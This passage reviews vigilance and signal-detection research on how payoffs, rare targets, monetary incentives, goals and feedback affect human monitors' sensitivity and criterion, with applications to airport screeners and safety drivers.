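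A 1972 experiment by Guralnick is a cleaner test of payoffs, because participants had to answer on every trial. They judged whether two vertical lines were the same length. One group gained a point for each correct answer and lost a point for each error. The other gained 10 points for a hit and lost 10 for a miss, but still gained only one point for a correct rejection and lost only one for a false alarm. The best β for the second group was a tenth of the first group's. With a d′ of 2, its cut-off should have been lower by 1.15 standard deviations, a large shift. Yet the two groups performed almost identically over eight sessions.

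However, the points were worth very little, since the only money was a $25 bonus for whoever had the highest total after eight days. Reece suggests that the bonus would have motivated only a highly competitive person, because anyone's chance of winning was small. Guralnick's result shows that telling people about an unequal scoring scheme may not be enough to change how they respond, but it doesn't show what would happen if each miss cost them money.

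### Why small payoffs are weak instructions

Even cash payoffs may give people little reason to find the best criterion. Winterfeldt and Edwards calculated how much a participant loses by using the wrong one. Payoffs show a participant what to do, they write, but "they don't punish him much for not doing it." When signals and non-signals are equally common and the payoffs are symmetrical, a cut-off one standard deviation from the best one costs only about 10 percent of the possible winnings. At a d′ of 2, the participant would be right 74 percent of the time instead of 84, and at one cent per correct answer would earn about a dollar less over 1,000 judgements.

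This may be why people tend to adjust their cut-off less than they should. In several detection experiments from the 1960s that Winterfeldt and Edwards cite, participants moved it in the right direction but not far enough, so they used "yes" and "no" more equally than would have paid best. Participants may also like being right, and so try to make fewer errors overall even when one kind of error costs much more. People differ in how far they shift their cut-off in response to rewards or the frequency of targets, and in experiments on recognition memory this was a stable individual trait.

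Winterfeldt and Edwards recommend larger sums and cite one experiment with up to $10 at stake on a single response. Multiplying every payoff by the same factor doesn't change the best criterion or the percentage a participant loses by missing it, but it increases the dollar loss. This doesn't settle whether larger rewards also slow the decline in performance over a long watch.

The same calculations reveal another way in which an incentive could appear to raise sensitivity. A participant's cut-off may wander from trial to trial instead of staying in one place. This blurs his responses, and the standard formula then underestimates his ability. If the cut-off varies normally around its average with a standard deviation of s, in the same units as d′, then:

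measured d′ = true d′/√(1 + s²)

With s equal to 1, a true d′ of 2.0 is measured as 1.4. Winterfeldt and Edwards find that this much wandering costs a participant less than 10 percent of his winnings, so he has little reason to be steadier. They conclude that most published values of d′ are too low. A large bonus that made people hold their cut-off steady could therefore raise measured d′ from 1.4 to 2.0 without making them any better at distinguishing signals from non-signals. The rise would come from a change in how people decide, not from fewer lapses of attention.

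### Rare targets in x-rays and luggage

Airport screeners and radiologists face a similar problem, except that they make a separate decision about each image. Most images contain no target. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that people miss a disturbing number of targets when targets are rare. Only about 0.3 percent of cases in routine mammography contain a tumour, whereas laboratory searches usually have a target half the time.

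That first experiment produced very few false alarms, so it was hard to tell why people missed more. In 2007 Wolfe and his colleagues used harder, more realistic images of luggage. Participants missed 20 percent of targets when half the bags contained one, and 46 percent when only 2 percent did. False alarms fell as misses rose, and d′ did not drop significantly, so the main change was a stricter criterion.

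People moved in the direction the formula prescribes, but perhaps not far enough to maximise the number of correct answers. Reducing the share of bags that contain targets from 50 percent to 2 percent multiplies the best β by 49. If d′ stayed at about 2 (an assumed value), the cut-off should have moved by 1.95 standard deviations, but the rise in misses corresponds to a shift of only 0.74. If participants had adjusted fully, they would have missed about 86 percent of the rare targets. An airport would not want its screeners to maximise correct answers in this way, because the consequences of the two errors are far from equal.

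Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) had people search cluttered scenes for a target and varied both how often it appeared and how much people gained or lost by detecting or missing it. People missed a larger share of targets when they were rarer, but larger rewards for finding them restored detection, much as a model of reward maximisation predicted. This result conflicts with Williges's conclusion that payoffs matter little, although an hour of continuous monitoring is a different task from a series of separate searches.

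A stricter criterion explains only some of the misses. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes the usual interpretation, in which people also give up searching sooner. If so, they miss some targets because they never looked at them, and a looser criterion wouldn't help with those. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) offers a more hopeful account, in which people get used to answering quickly and many of the misses are hasty responses they can correct if given the chance. But when Wolfe's group tested seven possible remedies, forcing people to answer more slowly didn't improve detection. Only an occasional burst of trials with frequent targets and feedback did.

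It matters to an employer which account is right. A reward for hits can loosen people's criterion for responding, which also produces more false alarms. If people are stopping their search too soon or answering too fast, a reward could raise hits without adding false alarms, provided it gets them to search longer or check their answers.

### Forced choice and motivated sensitivity

To test whether payoffs can improve detection itself, an experimenter can use forced choice, as Jane Mackworth and Taylor did with their clock. In the two-interval version, the listener hears two intervals, exactly one of which contains a signal, and chooses the one with the stronger evidence of a signal.

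If the evidence in the two intervals varies independently, with equally wide normal curves, the listener will be right with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the area under a standard normal curve up to a given point. With a d′ of 2, that is about 92 percent. He may still favour one interval, but this will lower his score if signals are equally common in both. So a greater willingness to report signals cannot explain a rise in accuracy when the stakes rise.

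In 1970 Calfee ran three auditory experiments of this kind. Signals were equally common in the two intervals, and so were the gains and losses. The payoff changed every 50 trials and was nothing, a tenth of a cent, half a cent or one cent. Detection increased noticeably in one experiment and significantly in another, but did not change in the third. Calfee suggested that with payoffs this small, the effect may depend on convincing participants that the money matters.

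These results challenge the claim that payoffs act only on the criterion, but they don't show that the listeners' hearing became more acute. Forced choice doesn't rule out lapses, so the payoffs may only have made people attend on more trials. Calfee found some support for this possibility. Errors were more likely after other errors, which suggests that attention fluctuated. Random noise in the evidence would have scattered the errors more evenly.

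Watson and Clopton had reported similar evidence a year earlier. They developed a method for changing a listener's motivation on demand and measuring, within seconds, how well he could detect signals in noise. Strong motivation improved detection in an orderly way, but the gains were small, generally less than those from making the tone one or two decibels louder. It also reduced the differences between listeners, which Watson and Clopton suggested might reflect an upper limit on what real listeners can do.

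Winterfeldt and Edwards cite earlier experiments by Swets and Sewall and by Lukaszewski and Elliott in which d′ stayed the same at different levels of motivation or payoff. These results conflict with the findings of Calfee and of Watson and Clopton, and Winterfeldt and Edwards do not resolve the conflict. The results may differ partly because of how motivated the participants already were. A listener who is already trying hard for the experimenter's sake can improve only a little when offered an extra cent, whereas a bored listener may improve a good deal.

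## Whether money buys more attention

The listeners in the forced-choice experiments had to concentrate for only a few seconds at a time, whereas a monitor has to stay attentive for an hour or a whole shift. Money could raise a monitor's performance throughout the watch or slow its decline. The evidence that it raises performance throughout is fairly good, but the evidence that it slows the decline comes mostly from ten-minute watches.

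### The US Army's money experiment

Bergum and Lehr tested the effect of money in one of their experiments at Fort Bliss. Each trainee sat in a soundproof booth with the 13-inch-wide ring of red lamps at eye level. The lamps lit in turn, each for about a tenth of a second, so that a single light seemed to jump around the ring 12 times a minute. When a lamp failed to light, the jump looked unusually long. Lamps were due to light every quarter of a second, or 14,400 times an hour, and failed only 12 of those times.

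Forty trainees practised for 20 minutes, rested for 10, and then kept watch for an hour. Half of them earned 20 cents for every failure they reported and lost 20 cents for every one they missed. A trainee who reported every failure earned $2.40, roughly $25 in today's money, and one who reported only half earned nothing. The other half of the group had no money at stake. After a 20-minute rest, everyone kept watch for another 90 minutes without pay.

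The paid trainees detected significantly more signals than the controls in the first 20 minutes, but not in the second or third. Bergum and Lehr's analysis of variance implies that, over the whole hour, the two groups' averages differed by less than half a signal out of 12. In the unpaid session, the previously paid trainees started level with the controls but did significantly worse in the second and third half-hours. By the same calculation, they detected about 1.5 fewer of that session's 18 signals on average. Neither overall difference is statistically significant, but on these figures the Army lost more detections by stopping the bonus than it had gained by paying it.

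Bergum and Lehr concluded that people who lose a reward end up less motivated than people who never had one. The timing fits this only partly, because disappointment over the lost pay should have shown at once, but the trainees stayed level with the controls for half an hour. The trainees may still have hoped to be paid, or the controls may have been less tired because they had never had a reason to hurry, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

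The early gain is also hard to interpret, because false alarms were not penalized and correct non-responses were not rewarded. Under those payoffs the best β is zero, and a trainee would have earned the most by pressing the button for every lamp. Trainees were told to press only when they had seen a failure, which presumably restrained them. But a trainee who was unsure whether he had seen a long jump could end up 40 cents better off by pressing, and would lose no money if he was wrong. A looser criterion could therefore account for the whole gain.

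Later authors, including Trach (2025), usually cite a 1964 journal article by Bergum and Lehr instead of the Army report. The article appears to describe the same experiment, so it isn't a second piece of evidence.

### Small losses and one large loss

A group in Boston has tested the effect of money on performance in a shorter and much busier task. Photographs of cities and mountains fade into one another every 0.8 seconds. Participants press a key for each city and hold back for mountains, which make up a tenth of the scenes. Mountains are therefore the signals, and holding back counts as a hit. People whose minds wander tend to keep pressing, so their typical error is to press for a mountain, whereas a safety driver who lapses fails to act.

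*Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (Esterman, Grosso and colleagues, 2016) describes the group's 2014 test of ordinary rewards. Some participants had no reward. Others could either shorten the session by performing well or earn money for accuracy, with or without regular updates on their winnings. Rewarded participants had a higher d′ and less variable response times than unrewarded ones. But d′ fell over the ten minutes in all four conditions, at rates that did not differ significantly.

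The higher d′ probably reflects fewer lapses, because an attentive person has little trouble telling a mountain from a city once the picture is clear. The steadier response times also suggest fewer lapses.

Esterman and colleagues suspected that the reward scheme might explain why performance still declined. If each error costs a little, the money still at stake shrinks as the session goes on, and participants may lose interest. They compared two versions of the task, each of which began with $18 that the participant could keep. In the small-loss version, each key press for a mountain cost 25 cents. In the large-loss version, participants lost the whole $18 if they pressed for a single mountain with a green outline. Participants were told that this mountain would appear at a random time, but it always appeared after ten minutes, and the analysis covers only those ten minutes. In both versions,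 participants also lost the money if they failed to press for the city just before a mountain that carried a penalty, which removed the incentive to press less.

Four groups did the task twice. The slopes below show how much d′ changed per minute.

| Group | People | First task | Slope | Second task | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 18 | Small losses | −0.08 | One large loss | −0.01 |
| 1b | 17 | One large loss | −0.105 | Small losses | −0.07 |
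| 2 | 18 | No money | −0.105 | One large loss | −0.003 |
| 3 | 18 | One large loss | −0.033 | One large loss | +0.017 |

A slope of −0.08 means that d′ falls by 0.8 over ten minutes, a substantial decline. In all three groups that did the large-loss version second, d′ did not decline significantly. Practice alone doesn't explain this, because d′ still declined in group 1b when it did the small-loss version second. In group 2, average d′ was 2.87 without money and 3.76 with the large loss. Assuming people failed to press for 2 percent of cities both times, they would have wrongly pressed for about 21 percent of mountains without money and 4 percent with the large loss. Some of that improvement may come from practice, since everyone in the group did the unpaid version first.

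The results conflict for groups that faced the large loss first. Groups 1b and 3 did the same thing in their first session, yet d′ fell three times as fast in group 1b, a statistically significant difference. Esterman and colleagues note that group 1b started unusually well and so had further to fall. The slope in group 3 was not significantly different from zero, but that is weak evidence that performance held up. With 18 people, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.075 to +0.01, so its lower end is close to the normal decline. The experimenters chose group sizes to detect very large effects, so they could easily have missed smaller ones.

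Another problem is that the incentive grew during the session. The total at stake stayed at $18 until the green mountain appeared, but the average cost of pressing for any one mountain rose. A 12-minute session contains about 90 mountains. If a participant thinks each is equally likely to be the green one, pressing for the first costs 20 cents on average. After ten minutes without it, only 15 mountains remain, and pressing for the next one costs $1.20 on average. In the small-loss version, the average is always 25 cents. The large loss may therefore have prevented the decline because the average cost of a press rose sixfold, at least for participants who had some idea of how long the session would last.

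A fatal crash is also a single large loss that comes without warning. But Esterman's participants knew their loss would come within minutes, while a safety driver may work for years without a crash and has no reason to think one is more likely late in a shift. Esterman and colleagues also acknowledge that performance could have declined in a longer session.

### Rewards, penalties and caution

Chidharom, Vogel and Rosenberg (2026), in *Not all benefits are equal*, compared gains with losses in a similar task. Thirty people spent about 35 minutes pressing a key for common characters, such as odd numbers, and holding back for rare ones, such as even numbers, which came up a tenth of the time. The incentive changed every 20 trials, and coloured squares showed the new one. Holding back correctly earned 20 cents in reward blocks, and pressing by mistake cost 20 cents in penalty blocks. Both rules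 applied in combined blocks, and neither applied in neutral blocks.

| Incentive | Wrong presses for rare characters | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 420 ms |
| Penalty | 21.4% | 439 ms |
| Reward | 17.8% | 442 ms |
| Both | 14.8% | 444 ms |

Every incentive reduced errors significantly. The combined incentive also reduced them more than the penalty alone, though reward and penalty did not differ significantly. Chidharom and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of motivation may add together. But the combined blocks had twice as much money at stake, since an error meant losing 20 cents and forgoing another 20. A 40-cent reward alone might have reduced errors just as much.

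The slower responses suggest that participants may have become more cautious rather than more attentive. In every block, they lost one cent if they failed to press for a common character. Neutral blocks offered no money for holding back, so the only financial incentive was to press every time. In the other blocks, holding back correctly was worth 20 or 40 cents. Participants who responded by waiting slightly longer before each press would have made fewer mistakes without attending any more closely. Chidharom and colleagues did not calculate d′ or a criterion, either of which would have helped to separate caution from better attention.

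Response times offer some evidence that attention did improve. They varied less in every paid condition, even after allowing for the slower average. The published averages imply a standard deviation of about 87 milliseconds without an incentive and 76 with the combined one. Adding the same short delay to every press would have made participants slower but no less variable. However, a cautious person may also make fewer hasty presses, which would reduce the variation. The blocks also differed in feedback. After a rare character, participants in neutral blocks saw "$0.00" whatever they had done, while those in paid blocks saw gains or losses.

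The experiment doesn't show whether money slowed the decline, because Chidharom and colleagues did not analyse changes over the 35 minutes. They leave that question for future work. Their design may also overstate the effect of a permanent bonus. The incentive changed about every 37 seconds, so participants could ease off in neutral blocks and save their effort for the paid ones, while a worker on a bonus all day has no such periods.

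### Money offered late in a watch

Another way to study the decline is to offer an incentive only after people have tired. Esterman and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Hopstaken and colleagues kept people on a task for two hours. Performance fell, and so did the widening of the pupils after each stimulus, a measure of arousal. Both recovered when the experimenters introduced an incentive, so the participants had evidently been capable of doing better all along.

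Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable Effects of Reward on P300 and EEG Spectra*, had twenty people work for 2 hours and 20 minutes without a break, identifying the middle letter in strings such as MMNMM. Participants could earn a monetary bonus for correct answers between minutes 20 and 40 and again between minutes 100 and 120, if they averaged more than 90 percent correct in those periods. The early offer made no difference, but the late one raised accuracy, shortened response times and reduced missed responses.

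Recovery was only partial. Liu and colleagues recorded the P300, a brain response that occurs when a person evaluates a stimulus. Over the session, it became smaller and came later. The late bonus restored its size but not its timing, so participants seem to have put in more effort while still processing the stimuli slowly.

These results look like the reverse of Bergum and Lehr's, in which money helped only at the beginning. The timing of the offer may explain the difference. The Army trainees had their incentive from the start and benefited for 20 minutes, and Liu's late bonus also lasted 20 minutes. Both results are compatible with a burst of effort that follows any new offer and then fades. If so, an employer could use a bonus to help a tired monitor through the last part of a shift, but not to keep him alert for all of it. The task also matters. Liu's participants had to answer every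 three seconds, and recovering from fatigue on such a task may be easier than staying alert for a signal that comes every five minutes.

### Goals and bonuses that are out of reach

Money doesn't always help. In 2021 Matthew Robison, Nash Unsworth and Gene Brewer published four experiments on goals, feedback and incentives, in which some methods reduced the decline in performance over time but none removed it. In the first, giving people a specific target, easy or hard, made their responses faster and reduced the decline, although they didn't report more motivation or fewer stray thoughts. In the second, a target combined with feedback had strong effects on both performance and engagement, and feedback increased engagement even without a target. The third added rewards for meeting the target. People offered a chance to leave early reported more motivation but performed no better, and cash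 had no effect on any measure. The fourth tried moderately difficult targets, which didn't help either.

In a version of the incentive experiment with 111 students, participants watched for a stimulus and responded as fast as they could for about half an hour. The cash group would receive $10 if their average response time stayed below 300 milliseconds. Their average was 346 in the first of five blocks and rose to 388 by the last. The group with the same target and no bonus slowed from 345 to 378. Most people in the cash group must have realised early on that they wouldn't get the money, and from then on it gave them no reason to try. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of money in general. Trach lists this work among the evidence that performance-based incentives reliably improve vigilance, but overlooks the cash result.

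Experimenters who pay for each response have had more success. Massar and colleagues (2016) offered no reward, a low one or a high one for each response faster than the participant's usual speed. Both performance and physiological arousal changed with the reward. Byrne, Kokmotou and colleagues (2020) adapted the method in *The cortical oscillatory patterns associated with varying levels of reward*. Their 29 participants did three ten-minute blocks in random order, in which each fast response earned nothing, 1p or 10p. The more they could earn, the faster they responded. The result was the same for 17 others, for whom the amount changed from trial to trial. A response counted as fast if it beat the person's own median time in practice, so everyone could expect to earn something. Robison and Nguyen (2023) reported that competition and reward structures "nearly eliminate" the decline over time,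 which also suggests that the design of a scheme matters at least as much as whether it involves money.

Faster responses don't necessarily mean fewer missed signals, though. Participants in Byrne's task had to respond when a cross disappeared from the middle of the screen, and they had nothing to confuse this with. They could have responded faster by keeping a finger tense on the button.

A good target may cost an employer less than a bonus and work as well. Strayer, Robison and Unsworth (2023) found that specific, difficult goals reduced lapses and weakened the effects of time on task. In one experiment, participants whose target got harder during the session had fewer very slow responses than those with no such target. Setting a target for a safety driver is more difficult because he has no response to make for hours at a time, and a quota of takeovers would encourage unnecessary ones.

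### Does attention run out?

Psychologists disagree about why performance declines, and incentives are one of the main ways to test their theories. According to resource theories, sustained attention draws on a limited supply that runs down with use and needs rest to recover. A bonus might make people use more of that supply, but this should exhaust it sooner. According to the opportunity-cost theory, which Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013, nothing runs out. People can't use the same mental capacities for two things at once, and they experience the value of what they are giving up as effort. They switch when the alternatives seem worth more than the task, so a large enough incentive should bring them back at any time.

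Byrne's experiment directly measured how unpleasant people found sustained attention. Participants chose between repeating the watch for one minute for a small payment and repeating it for longer, up to 30 minutes, for £12. They had to stay in the laboratory for the full half-hour either way, so choosing the shorter watch didn't let them leave early. Every participant valued the £12 less when it required 30 minutes of watching than when it required five. Sustained attention was therefore unpleasant enough that people would give up money to avoid it.

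A strict resource theory has difficulty explaining why tired participants recovered without rest after two hours of work in Hopstaken's study and 100 minutes in Liu's. A defender could reply that people keep some of the resource in reserve and release it when they have a good reason to. That may be true, and it fits the incomplete recovery in Liu's study. But unless the theory also specifies the size of the reserve, it is compatible with almost any result.

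The 2016 results count against a compromise that Esterman's 2014 experiment had seemed to favour, in which motivation determines the level of performance and depletion determines its decline. A large loss prevented the decline in people who had already done the task for ten minutes and who, if anything, should have been more depleted than the beginners in group 1b. Esterman and colleagues suggest that a new task demands more working memory and so may deplete people in a way that a familiar one doesn't.

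The opportunity-cost theory also has trouble explaining why performance declines under constant pay. In Esterman's small-loss version, each mistake cost 25 cents throughout, so a participant weighing the benefits and drawbacks of attending moment by moment had as much reason to attend at the end as at the beginning. So did Bergum and Lehr's trainees, who stood to gain or lose 20 cents per signal for the whole hour. To explain why their performance declined, we have to assume that people respond to the total they can still win, or that their own thoughts become more attractive as boredom grows. Both assumptions are plausible, but if alternatives can become more attractive by themselves, a decline under constant pay no longer counts against the theory.

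It also treats inattention as something like a choice, but much inattention doesn't feel like one. The 111 students in the incentive experiment were asked at intervals what they had been thinking about. They reported unintentional mind-wandering about a quarter of the time and intentional mind-wandering about one time in 20. Neither cash nor the chance to leave early changed these proportions significantly. However, people may be poor judges of their own intentions, and they can decide to let their minds wander without being aware of it.

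Motivation does seem to reduce inattention that is more deliberate. *Inattention over time-on-task* (2025) reports two studies in which participants did a memory task with other media available. They turned to those media more as time went on, and their performance fell. Both changes were smaller in people who had received motivating instructions. In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025) had 310 students do a ten-minute online task and then rate how motivated they had been. Mind-wandering and the variability of response times increased less in the more motivated students, but their accuracy declined no less than other students' did. The study did not manipulate motivation, and students who felt they had done well may have given themselves higher ratings afterwards.

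Chidharom and colleagues propose a third theory, goal competition. In this theory, people hold several goals in mind at once, and the more beneficial a goal seems, the more strongly it stays active. A lapse happens when another goal becomes more active than the goal of doing the task. In an earlier experiment, the researchers had participants switch between sorting faces and sorting scenes, and lapses were more common around the switches. When only one task paid, people lapsed less on that task but more when they had to switch from it to the unpaid one.

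Goal competition goes beyond the other theories on that last finding, because it implies that a reward for one activity can harm attention to another. Suppose a company pays its safety drivers for detailed notes on the software's behaviour, and pays nothing extra for watching the road. The notes would become a competing goal, and a driver might be composing one when a pedestrian steps out. Otherwise goal competition and opportunity cost make much the same predictions, as Chidharom and colleagues acknowledge. They found that rewards and penalties reduced errors, which supports both theories equally. The result is also consistent with a resource theory, since their participants worked for money in short bursts and the analysis didn't test for a decline.

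### When the stakes are very high

The sums in these experiments were small, from a few cents for a response to $18 for a session, and we can't assume that larger sums would have a larger effect. *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy, Loewenstein and Mazar, 2009) describes an experiment in rural India, where the researchers could afford to offer bonuses that were very large by local standards. Participants played six games that tested memory, creativity and motor skill. The largest possible winnings were about half a year's spending for a typical resident. People who could win that much did worse than those who could win a tenth or a hundredth of it.

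In another of their experiments, students in the United States could win either a modest sum or ten times as much. The larger reward improved their performance at alternately pressing two keys as fast as possible, but worsened it at finding numbers that added up to a given total. Extra effort evidently helps when a task requires only effort. When a task requires thought, pressure may distract people with worry about the result, or make them attend too closely to things they normally do without thinking.

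A safety driver's job contains both kinds of task. Watching an empty road for hours depends heavily on effort, and high stakes might improve it. Deciding within a second or two whether the car has seen a cyclist, and steering around him if it hasn't, is closer to the kind of task that suffers under high stakes. Esterman and colleagues note that arousal can also worsen the vigilance decrement in some circumstances, but their data don't show that the threat of losing $18 did so. Group 1b, which faced the threat without practice, declined at 0.105 a minute, the same rate as the people in group 2 who began with no money at stake.

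## Feedback on hits, misses and false alarms

In Robison's experiments, feedback made people more engaged in a dull task, while cash had no effect. This kind of feedback, which psychologists call knowledge of results, tells a monitor whether a response was correct or how fast it was. Norman Mackworth found in the 1940s that it reduced or eliminated the decline in performance over a watch, but later experimenters have disagreed about what it improves, and some have found no benefit.

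Feedback can change people's monitoring performance in several ways. They may learn what a signal looks like, which raises sensitivity (d′) and should last after the feedback stops. They may discover that they respond too often or too rarely, and adjust their response criterion. They may set a target, such as beating their last response time. Feedback may also keep them alert merely by breaking the monotony, whether or not they learn anything from it. Diaz and Hancock (2025), in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, cite a 1963 experiment by Loeb and Schmidt in which even feedback unrelated to people's performance helped keep their responses from slowing.

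### Which outcomes to report

Szalma, Hancock and colleagues (2006), in *Training for vigilance*, tested whether it matters which outcomes a monitor is told about. They had 110 students watch a simulated chemical plant display for half an hour. The display showed a four-sided figure whose corners represented pressure, temperature, flow in and flow out. A square or kite meant conditions were normal. Any other shape was a signal, because it meant pressure and temperature had both risen and the flows no longer matched. Figures appeared 30 times a minute for half a second each, and on average two of the 30 were signals.

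The students worked in five groups of 22. A recorded voice said "correct" after hits for one group, "miss" after misses for another and "false alarm" after false alarms for a third. A fourth group heard all three. The control group heard "saved" after every response, so that they also heard a voice but got no feedback on their performance.

Students who received feedback only on hits, or on hits, misses and false alarms together, had higher sensitivity than the control group. Szalma and colleagues measured sensitivity with A′, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. It averaged 0.81 in the control group, 0.89 with feedback on hits and 0.92 with feedback on all three outcomes. Students who received feedback only on misses or only on false alarms did not differ significantly from the controls.

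The four feedback groups did not differ significantly from one another, and with 22 people in each, the experiment could not rank them reliably. The miss and false-alarm groups together averaged about 0.87, inferred from the published averages, which is much closer to the hit group's score than to the controls'. These results therefore don't show that feedback on hits works and feedback on errors fails.

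The evidence that full feedback improved discrimination is stronger. A′ tends to fall as the criterion moves away from neutral, and the full-feedback group was significantly stricter than the controls, so A′ probably understates that group's advantage. As a rough guide, a monitor with the control group's average scores would detect about 61 percent of signals and respond to 18 percent of non-signals, while one with the full-feedback group's averages would detect 71 percent and respond to 2 percent. Attending for more of the time would not by itself produce this pattern, because it should increase false alarms as well as hits.

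The students presumably learned to recognise the shapes. If so, they learned quickly, since the benefit of feedback did not change significantly over the half-hour.

In a 1985 experiment, Dittmar, Warm and Dember asked people to watch a vertical line for increases in length. Feedback on hits or on false alarms raised sensitivity and reduced its decline, but feedback on misses did neither. Feedback on hits and feedback on false alarms carry the same information. Someone who hears "correct" after some responses can infer from silence that the others were false alarms, and someone who hears only "false alarm" can infer that the others were hits. Feedback on misses concerns events that drew no response. By the time someone hears "miss", the longer line has gone, and they may not have noticed anything about it that they could use next time. Dittmar, Warm and Dember gave a similar explanation for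 their results.

Szalma and colleagues suggest that they could not reproduce all of these findings because the tasks differed. Sensitivity did not decline over time in their experiment, so there was no decline for feedback to prevent. In earlier work, displays that combine several readings into one shape had reduced the decline in performance over time without feedback.

Feedback also affected how the students felt. Everyone finished more distressed and less engaged than they began, but engagement fell by only 0.38 standard deviations with full feedback, compared with 1.25 in the control group. Negative feedback did not hurt pessimists' performance, although Szalma and colleagues had expected it to do so by turning their attention from the task to themselves. Feedback on false alarms eased distress only among the less pessimistic students.

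### Positive and negative predictive power

Several of the same researchers got a different result in another experiment published that year. Szalma, Hancock and colleagues (2006), in *Training For Vigilance: Using Predictive Power To Evaluate Feedback Effectiveness*, compared continuous feedback, partial feedback and none. Feedback made people stricter but did not raise their sensitivity. The researchers also calculated two measures that are common in medical testing:

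Positive predictive power = hits/(hits + false alarms)

Negative predictive power = correct non-responses/(correct non-responses + misses)

Feedback raised positive predictive power, the share of responses that were right, and the continuous and partial schedules raised it equally. Feedback also lowered negative predictive power, the share of non-responses that were right. For a safety driver, the first measure is the share of takeovers that the situation called for, and the second is the share of non-takeovers that were safe.

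A stricter criterion produces this pattern without a change in discrimination. The table applies both measures to the monitor from the first section, who faces 20 signals and 1,000 non-signals and whose d′ stays at 2.93.

| Cut-off | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Positive predictive power | Negative predictive power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 19 | 1 | 100 | 16% | 99.9% |
| As in the example | 18 | 2 | 50 | 26% | 99.8% |
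| Stricter | 14.5 | 5.5 | 10 | 59% | 99.4% |
| Very strict | 8.7 | 11.3 | 1 | 90% | 98.9% |

Between the second and third rows, the monitor misses almost three times as many signals, but positive predictive power more than doubles, so a manager might well conclude that performance had improved. Negative predictive power hardly changes because correct non-responses are so numerous. Positive predictive power also depends on how common signals are. If the monitor in the second row faced 1 signal per 1,000 non-signals instead of 20, his positive predictive power would fall from 26 percent to less than 2 percent, even though he was watching just as well.

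The table also suggests why feedback makes people stricter. In the second row, the monitor makes 50 false alarms and two misses. If he hears about every error and weighs them equally, nearly all the criticism is for responding too readily, and the easiest way to reduce it is to respond less. A company that reported each needless takeover and each missed hazard as one error would therefore teach its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

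Feedback may also help people learn how rare signals are. Monitors without feedback often learn this on their own, and Craig attributed much of the decrement to this learning. In the chemical-plant experiment, the students became stricter about reporting signals over the half-hour whether or not they had feedback.

### Feedback without a vigil

By far the largest experiments on feedback and sensitivity, reported in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* (Haddara and Rahnev, 2022), tested 518 people online but did not have them watch for rare events. In the main experiment, 443 people looked at grids of 49 letters for half a second each and judged whether each had more Xs or Os. About half of them saw "correct" or "wrong" after each of 330 judgements.

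Feedback did not improve discrimination. Average d′ was 1.79 with feedback and 1.80 without, and the data were about nine times as likely if feedback had no effect as if it had one. In a second experiment, the analysis covered 60 of the 75 people who practised for seven days. Both groups improved with practice, but the group given feedback did not improve more than the group without it, even after 3,500 judgements.

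People did adjust their criterion, however. Some favoured X and others favoured O, and these preferences were weaker with feedback. The standard deviation of c across people was 0.21 with feedback and 0.25 without, which was statistically significant, though not strongly so (p = 0.035). The change appeared within the first 30 judgements. The feedback group also answered about 90 milliseconds faster.

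Everyone in the main experiment then judged whether grids contained more red or blue circles, this time without feedback. The improvement in the criterion disappeared, but about half of the gain in speed remained. An employer who trains monitors on one task should therefore not assume that a better criterion will carry over to another, even a very similar one.

Haddara and Rahnev conclude that feedback helps people change their strategy but does not directly improve perception. However, people in their task had little to learn about what the signal looked like, because everyone already knew an X from an O, whereas the students at the simulated chemical plant had to learn which odd shapes mattered. The grids also provide little evidence about lapses, because people could answer in their own time and the analysis left out answers that took more than two seconds, which are among the most likely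 to reflect a wandering mind.

### Watches on which feedback failed

In the US Army's experiment on feedback, Bergum and Lehr used the same ring of lamps as in their test of money. They added two indicators in the middle, one that glowed green after a hit and one that glowed red after a miss. Neither lit up after a false alarm. For an hour, 20 trainees got feedback on every signal, 20 on a random half of the signals, and 20 on none. After a rest, all 60 kept watch for another 90 minutes without feedback.

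Trainees with full feedback detected the most signals in the first hour, followed by those with partial feedback and then the controls, but the differences were not significant. The groups also did not differ significantly after the feedback stopped. Detections declined significantly in both sessions. Bergum and Lehr say the result is contrary to the usual finding and suggest that feedback is less generally effective than psychologists had thought.

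The lack of significant differences is only weak evidence that feedback has no effect. Feedback on hits raised sensitivity by about 0.6 standard deviations in the chemical-plant experiment, and a comparison of two groups of 20 has a slightly less than even chance of detecting a difference of that size. A real but moderate benefit could therefore put the groups in the expected order without producing significant differences between them.

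In another of the Army's experiments, the trainees learned their scores only once. Before a watch of two and a quarter hours, an experimenter read out each man's percentage of correct detections in a 20-minute practice session, from an official roster and in front of three others. These trainees did slightly better than controls in every period, but again the difference was not significant. Older trainees tended to do better after hearing their scores (a correlation of 0.45 with age), and Bergum and Lehr suggest that the effect may depend on maturity. But the correlation was 0.21 among the controls, and with 20 men in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance.

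Feedback did not prevent the vigilance decrement in pairs of monitors either. In a 1996 study, *Multiple Monitors and Knowledge of Results in Vigilance*, people worked alone or in pairs on a task that required them to compare each event with a remembered standard. They received feedback on hits, false alarms or misses, or no feedback. Earlier experiments, by contrast, had found that a second monitor and feedback each improved performance, and that some kinds of feedback even eliminated the decrement.

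### Feedback on speed

Many experimenters have given people feedback on their speed rather than their accuracy. Diaz and Hancock summarise a systematic review of feedback research that they wrote with G. M. Hancock and listed in 2025 as still under review. It found that people who get feedback on accuracy tend to become more accurate but slower, while people who get feedback on speed tend to become faster but less accurate. Diaz and Hancock say that much of the literature reports only one of these measures. If the review is right, experimenters who do this can easily mistake a trade-off for an improvement.

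They therefore measured both in their own experiment. They recruited 160 students and analysed data from 119, each of whom watched two-digit numbers for half an hour. A signal was a number whose digits were equal or differed by one, and an average of two signals appeared per minute. One group saw the words "Hit", "Miss" or "False Alarm" along with their response time in milliseconds. Another saw a smiling face after a hit and an angry one after an error. The rest saw the word "Saved", a neutral face or nothing.

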